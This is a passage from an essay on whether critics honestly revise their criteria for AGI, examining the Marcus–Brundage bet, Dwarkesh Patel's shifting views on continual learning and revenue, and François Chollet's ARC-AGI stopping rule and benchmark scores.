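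The argument here is mostly about "reliably" and "bug-free". Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will succeed half the time on software engineering tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided the tasks are easy to check and need few new ideas. If AI has to succeed 90% of the time, the forecast drops to tasks that would take a person something like hours or days. So Brundage and Marcus could disagree about whether the same model passes if they require different success rates.

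Human programmers rarely write 10,000 lines of code without a bug, so judges who take "bug-free" literally will demand more than the human-level reliability in Marcus's definition. A reader also pointed out that 10,000 lines can contain far more logic in one programming language than in another.

The bet requires AI to make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries with little or no human involvement. Two days after the Riemann announcement, Marcus, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it did not mean that AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and Marcus thought current AI could not have done it alone. The condition about human involvement was already in the bet in December 2024, so Marcus did not add it in response to the result.

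That reply works less well against OpenAI's October results. Zvi writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Marcus's objection this time, in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), was that OpenAI had disclosed too little for him to tell whether the system was a legitimate step toward AGI or only exploited the fact that a computer can check mathematics. This is consistent with his definition, since a system that was brilliant at mathematics and useless elsewhere would not be general.

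Whether the October results meet the discovery task depends largely on what "paradigm-shifting" means. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so the judges will also have to decide what is equivalent to one. Some mathematicians have found AI's results correct but unsatisfying. In July, AI settled another well-known problem, the Jacobian conjecture. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago told Fortune (2026) that one could check the answer, “but it would be nice to be able to tell a story”. Marcus says that the Riemann proof runs to 250,000 pages and has not yet taught anyone general lessons about how to do mathematics. A judge could reasonably hold that a paradigm shift has to change how other people think. Another could reply that solving the most famous problem in the field is enough, but would then have to ask how much credit belongs to Alpöge.

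**Books and screenplays.** Here the dispute is still about ability. *hurtling through 2026* had set a lower bar for the year, which was to make an original text adventure from a one-paragraph prompt, with at least ten hours of play and as good as an admired example of the genre. The two AI models consulted for the piece rated this as clearly not met. "Pulitzer-caliber" is also vague, but one reader of the bet suggested a fair way to settle it. Judges would read unfamiliar books without knowing who wrote them, and AI would pass if they ranked its book with the prizewinners.

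**Novels and films.** DeLong's *MAMLMs Still Epic Fail Open‑Book, Closed‑World, Finite‑List, Obvious Ground Truth Tasks* (February 2026) counted nine successive failures on one question about the line-up at Ashford Meadow in George R. R. Martin's *The Hedge Knight*. The question had a single, well-defined answer. This is a real failure of reliability, but it involves only one question and systems that are now most of a year old, and it tests memory for a list more than understanding of characters' motives. For novels, the dispute is mainly about whether systems answer questions "reliably". Whether they meet the criterion for films is less certain, because they must also follow pictures, sound and timing for two hours and know when to laugh.

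Marcus does not expect an AI to settle film endings that divide the audience. When a reader asked about such films, he replied that a great answer would be “hard to say”, with considerations on each side.

Language models already write fluent biographies and legal briefs, so the argument is about how often they make things up. One reader complained that the bet doesn't address repeatability, and that a single brief without invented cases could be a fluke. The judges need to set a number of attempts and, ideally, compare the models' errors with those of working lawyers and journalists.

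The bet's video game criterion requires a system that can learn almost any new game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. The closest evidence is GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3. In a post that Marcus quoted, ARC Prize said the model surpassed human performance on 96% of the levels. There is now little doubt that the model can learn new rules quickly. It is still unclear how far that ability extends to the long, fast-moving games that people buy, and so how close the model comes to learning "almost any" game.

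### Could Marcus lose the 2022 offer?

Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which the 2024 bet left out, is the task of the original five least likely to prove Marcus wrong, because humanoid robots are not about to manage it. In September 2026 he asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about Musk's plans for such robots, and Brooks answered that no deployed humanoid was anywhere near even 1% as productive as a human.

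AI would therefore have to do three of the other four by 2029. It is close on proofs and probably on novels. If the judges read "bug-free" as "no buggier than a good programmer's work", it may manage the coding task too, and the film task gives it another chance to reach three. The single-system rule may not help Marcus much, since versions of Claude worked on both the Bun rewrite and the Riemann proof.

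Forecasters saw the difference between the two tests early. In January 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of beating Brundage, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. They also gave AI a 96% chance of achieving more than two of Marcus's proposed tasks before 2030.

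## When is it reasonable to revise the criteria for AGI?

Unlike Marcus, who denies moving the goalposts, Dwarkesh Patel admits that he moved his and argues that he was right to. He explains what he thinks the old criteria missed in a 2025 essay, and defends the revision itself in a second essay later that year.

### An employee who never learns

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, published in June, Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours trying to build language-model tools for his podcast to tidy up transcripts, pick out clips to post and help him write essays. He rated them five out of ten, which he found impressive, but they never got better. A model might pick up his taste halfway through an essay, after he had rewritten the first few paragraphs, and then lose it when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student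 away at the first mistake and giving the next one written notes on what went wrong.

He argued that people are useful at work mainly because they build up context and learn from their failures, and less because of raw intelligence. Models lack this continual learning, so he expected that less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear if AI progress stopped. He gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and even odds that it could learn any white-collar job as well as a human by 2032. For example, after six months an AI video editor would understand his preferences and his audience as well as a human editor would.

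Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that other weaknesses usually held the models back. At software engineering, they could not yet match a person given three hours, typically because they got confused or were bad at acting on their own. He also noted that people often count how fast someone learns on the job as part of intelligence, whereas Patel had separated the two. This second point helps Patel more than it hurts him, because if AGI means abilities as adaptable as a human's, then learning on the job was always part of the idea, and requiring it now does not add a new criterion.

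In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, Miessler replied more bluntly that the trouble was a "Skill Issue" and that the limits exist only for people who aren't fully using the technology. One podcaster's experience is certainly weak evidence about the whole economy.

### From failed tests to a new criterion

The defense of moving goalposts came in December, when Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, granted that the charge against skeptics is often fair. He also made an unusual admission. If someone had shown him Gemini 3, then Google's newest model, in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work, meaning jobs such as law or accounting that consist mostly of handling information. His argument runs roughly as follows:

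1. People thought that general understanding, reasoning and few-shot learning (picking up a task from a few examples) would be enough for AGI.
2. Models now have all three.
3. AGI means, say, being able to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely, and no model can do that.
4. So the three abilities were not enough, and there is more to intelligence and labor than people realized.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Marcus would probably reject the second premise, since he doubts that models reason reliably. Chen and his colleagues, who argued in Nature that AGI is already here, would reject the economic definition in the third.

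If the premises hold, they justify replacing a proxy test without changing the target. An employer who finds that applicants with top marks can't do the job will stop relying on marks, but the job hasn't changed. The employer still needs some way other than marks to tell that the work is going badly. Similarly, Patel needs evidence that AGI is absent that is independent of his own sense that the models lack something, because otherwise he could keep finding new things for them to lack.

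It is less clear that Patel kept his criteria the same. He writes that AI has in many ways surpassed "what I would have defined as AGI in the past", and that his previous definition was too narrow. Taken literally, this means that the three abilities were his definition, that models met it, and that he then chose a harder one. The remark about Gemini 3 suggests a milder reading, that in 2020 he was already thinking about automated office work and misjudged what it would take. Readers can check Marcus's open letter, but Patel quotes nothing he wrote in 2020, so they can't tell which reading is right.

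He is also inconsistent about the threshold. The definition sets it at 95% of knowledge-work jobs, but he predicts that by 2030 AI won't have automated "all knowledge work". The last 5% of jobs could easily take the longest to automate. If he requires them too before he calls a system AGI, he will have changed the target as well as the proxy.

### Is revenue a fair measure?

Patel's main evidence that models can't do these jobs is how little AI companies earn compared with knowledge workers. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, and he says the AI companies' revenue is "4 orders of magnitude" off, or ten thousand times too small. That is an exaggeration, though a thousandfold gap would support his argument just as well. TBPN Digest (2025), summarizing a July 2025 interview with him, put OpenAI's revenue at about $10 billion a year. Ten thousand times that is $100 trillion,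 close to the output of the whole world economy. If knowledge workers earn $30 trillion, the gap with OpenAI alone is about three thousandfold, and the other AI companies' revenue narrows it further.

Falling prices are a bigger problem. If competition pushed the price of AI labor down to 1% of a human wage, AI could do $10 trillion worth of work and bring in only $100 billion. Patel himself expects competition between the labs to stay fierce. He also forecasts that by 2030 they will earn hundreds of billions of dollars without having automated all knowledge work. But revenue of that size would also fit a world in which AI did a large part of office work very cheaply. The figure is not a bold one either, since a company that earned $10 billion a year in mid-2025 would reach $100 billion by the end of 2030 if its revenue doubled every twenty months.

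High revenue can also be misleading as evidence of AGI, because a collection of narrow programs could earn it. Marcus gave the same reason for not defining AGI by profit.

Patel dismisses as "cope" the usual explanation for low revenue, that businesses take years to adopt any new technology. He borrows a reply from the writer Steven Byrnes: skilled immigrants fit into the economy immediately, and AGI could do whatever they do. Patel adds that an AI worker should be easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. A company that had found one good AI worker could also start another copy instead of risking a bad hire.

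This is a strong reply to anyone who says that today's models already match human employees and that managers just haven't noticed, but it is a weaker measure of how much the models lack. An immigrant has a legal identity and can take responsibility for mistakes, and companies have long experience of supervising people. An AI with the same abilities would start without those advantages, so some delay in adoption would be compatible with AGI. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Zvi expects capabilities, adoption or both to grow exponentially, with very uneven effects until change suddenly arrives in particular places. If so, low revenue in one year is a poor guide to revenue in the next.

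Patel's story about a dinner is better evidence than revenue because it identifies an ability that people have and models lack. A biologist told him that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that one could easily train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because a new human colleague would learn how the lab prepares its slides without anyone building a training program, and would then learn the next small task the same way.

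A more direct test would be to put AI into a random sample of knowledge-work jobs for six months, as in Patel's example of the video editor, and count how many employers would rather keep it than go back to a person. This would measure the target he names, and prices and the habits of other companies would have little effect on the result.

### What would prove Patel wrong?

Patel expects to revise his criteria again. He wrote in 2025 that in 2030 he will be saying there has been a lot of progress but "We also need X, Y, and Z". This can sound as if he is making his excuse in advance and no machine could ever satisfy him.

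His view can still be proved wrong, as long as he doesn't change his definition. If AI can automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs by 2030, it is AGI by his own definition, and his forecast was wrong. Without the forecast, his claim that something is missing would be impossible to refute only if he raised the required share of jobs each time AI got near it.

It also counts in Patel's favor that he already says progress on continual learning will not be enough by 2030. Someone who expects to reach that conclusion later ought to believe it now. He thinks the labs will have made significant progress by then, but that learning at a human level may take five to ten years. He therefore treats continual learning as necessary for AGI, without promising that the next advance will bring AGI. He came closer to promising that in June, when he wrote that an AI that could learn on the job might quickly become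 superintelligent without further advances in algorithms.

On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expects superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, by 2030 and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year he would probably have said it was at least the better part of a decade away. AI's progress in mathematics did a lot to persuade him. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by the autumn of 2026 one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven questions that each carry a million-dollar reward. He thinks AI will make similar progress in AI research, because researchers can measure whether a new method works.

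This reverses part of the December essay, in which he found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's basic ability to learn would work out how to build AGI. He now expects systems that are good at AI research but still bad at much else to produce general ones.

Eleven days later, Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, called GPT-6 "narrow intelligence" because it can solve Millennium Prize problems but "can't be my video editor". He named the same job in June 2025, so he has changed the date by several years but barely changed the test. His repeating the complaint also makes Miessler's explanation less likely, since Patel says he uses AI every day and has had another seventeen months, with much better models, to learn the skill.

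Patel has used his terms less consistently. In June 2025 he described the model that had built him a working application as "baby general intelligence", yet he calls the far stronger GPT-6 narrow. He also says that people differ from current AI in how fast they master a new video game, although GPT-6 Astra had already outdone the typical human tester at the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. He may have bigger games in mind than these small puzzles, but if so, he should say that before a model masters the bigger games too.

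### A rule for when to stop

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmarks, proposes a different way to avoid endless revision. In December 2024, after OpenAI's o3 model did well on the first version, he said he would stop making new versions once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By his rule, AGI will have arrived at that point.

The rule doesn't require figures for revenue or jobs. It goes with the definition of AGI in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Each version of the ARC-AGI benchmark is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that target.

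According to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, the first two versions of the ARC-AGI benchmark measured passive fluid intelligence, while the third is interactive. In practice, the first two required working out the rule behind a few colored grids. The latest results for the second and third versions come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Version | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few grids and apply it | 87.5% for o3 in December 2024, with a very large computing budget |
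| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Harder grid puzzles | 91.25% for the winner of the 2026 competition, against 24.03% for the 2025 winner |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% with a provider adapter, 70.3% in the standard set-up; Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2% in the standard set-up |
| ARC-AGI-4 (planned for early 2027) | Create new ideas | None yet |

The two scores for GPT-6.2 Astra differ because the standard set-up, unlike the adapter, lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The earlier GPT-6 Astra had a similar gap between its scores, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributed the higher one to the software.

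The standard set-up is right for comparing companies because it treats them all alike. For comparing AI with people, the adapter seems fairer because it lets a model keep its earlier reasoning, as a person playing a game would. By that comparison, AI has already beaten ARC-AGI-3, about six months after its launch. The first version took about five years to beat, and the second took less than two.

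An obvious objection is that announcing a fourth version just as models master the third is itself moving the goalposts. ARC Prize even writes that as AI advances, "our benchmarks must advance with them". Chollet's stopping rule answers most of this objection. He never treated a high score on any one version as sufficient for AGI, and his rule implies that he will keep making new versions for as long as he can find tasks that people do easily and machines don't. A new benchmark of such tasks is evidence that the gap between people and machines remains. If the designers try hard and fail to make one, they are committed to saying that the gap has closed.

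ARC-AGI-4 will show how seriously ARC Prize takes the rule. Faisal reports that it is aimed at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas. The designers' tests showed that ordinary people could solve every environment in ARC-AGI-3. If ordinary people can also solve the tasks in the fourth version, it will satisfy the rule. But most people rarely invent anything important, and if they find the new tasks hard too, ARC Prize will have replaced a test of abilities that people have and AI lacks with a test of abilities that hardly anyone has. Marcus and Brundage did much the same when they included prize-level books and discoveries in their bet.

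The rule has its own weakness, because test designers look specifically for tasks that machines do badly. A machine could be as broadly capable as a person and still have a few odd gaps, just as people fail at some tasks that are easy for machines. Under the rule, a single remaining puzzle would prevent that machine from ever counting as AGI. A more reasonable rule would require only that designers can no longer find such tasks without a long search, and would set the length of that search in advance.

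The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no single level of ability brings sudden economic effects or makes clear what to do next. The effects depend on adoption, which they expect to be slow, so they accept the explanation that Patel calls cope. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reaches a similar conclusion about schools. He doesn't think GPT-6 Astra proves that AGI has arrived, but he says a system can make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete without meeting every philosopher's definition. This is sensible advice for a teacher planning next year's lessons, but it doesn't help determine whether people who have already said what would convince them meant it.

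### The marks of an honest revision

Someone who revises the criteria honestly first admits that a machine met the old one. Patel does this plainly, and so did Hofstadter when he said that chess had turned out not to require thought. A critic who names the next task without admitting this leaves it unclear whether the last one ever mattered.

People who revise their criteria should also explain what about the test or the machine made the old criterion misleading. "It can't be intelligence, because a computer did it" could excuse any failed criterion. Patel explains that a model can do a task well and still not improve at it, which other people can check. His explanation would be better if he also said why he overlooked this in 2020, when he could already see that people learn on the job.

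Most important, the new criterion has to be stated before the result is known. Patel's video editor example meets this requirement, because he named the job in June 2025 and no model can yet do it. His "X, Y, and Z" doesn't meet it until he says what the letters stand for. Chollet's rule came before ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't specify how long the search for new tasks should go on.

Finally, someone who revises the criteria honestly also updates their forecasts. Progress is faster than they thought if machines meet a criterion sooner than expected, but there is further to go than they thought if meeting it turns out not to bring AGI. Someone who raises the requirements after every success and always says that AGI is twenty years away is ignoring both kinds of evidence. Patel responded mainly to the second kind in 2025, when he lengthened his timelines after working with the models, and mainly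 to the first in 2026, when he shortened them after the results in mathematics.
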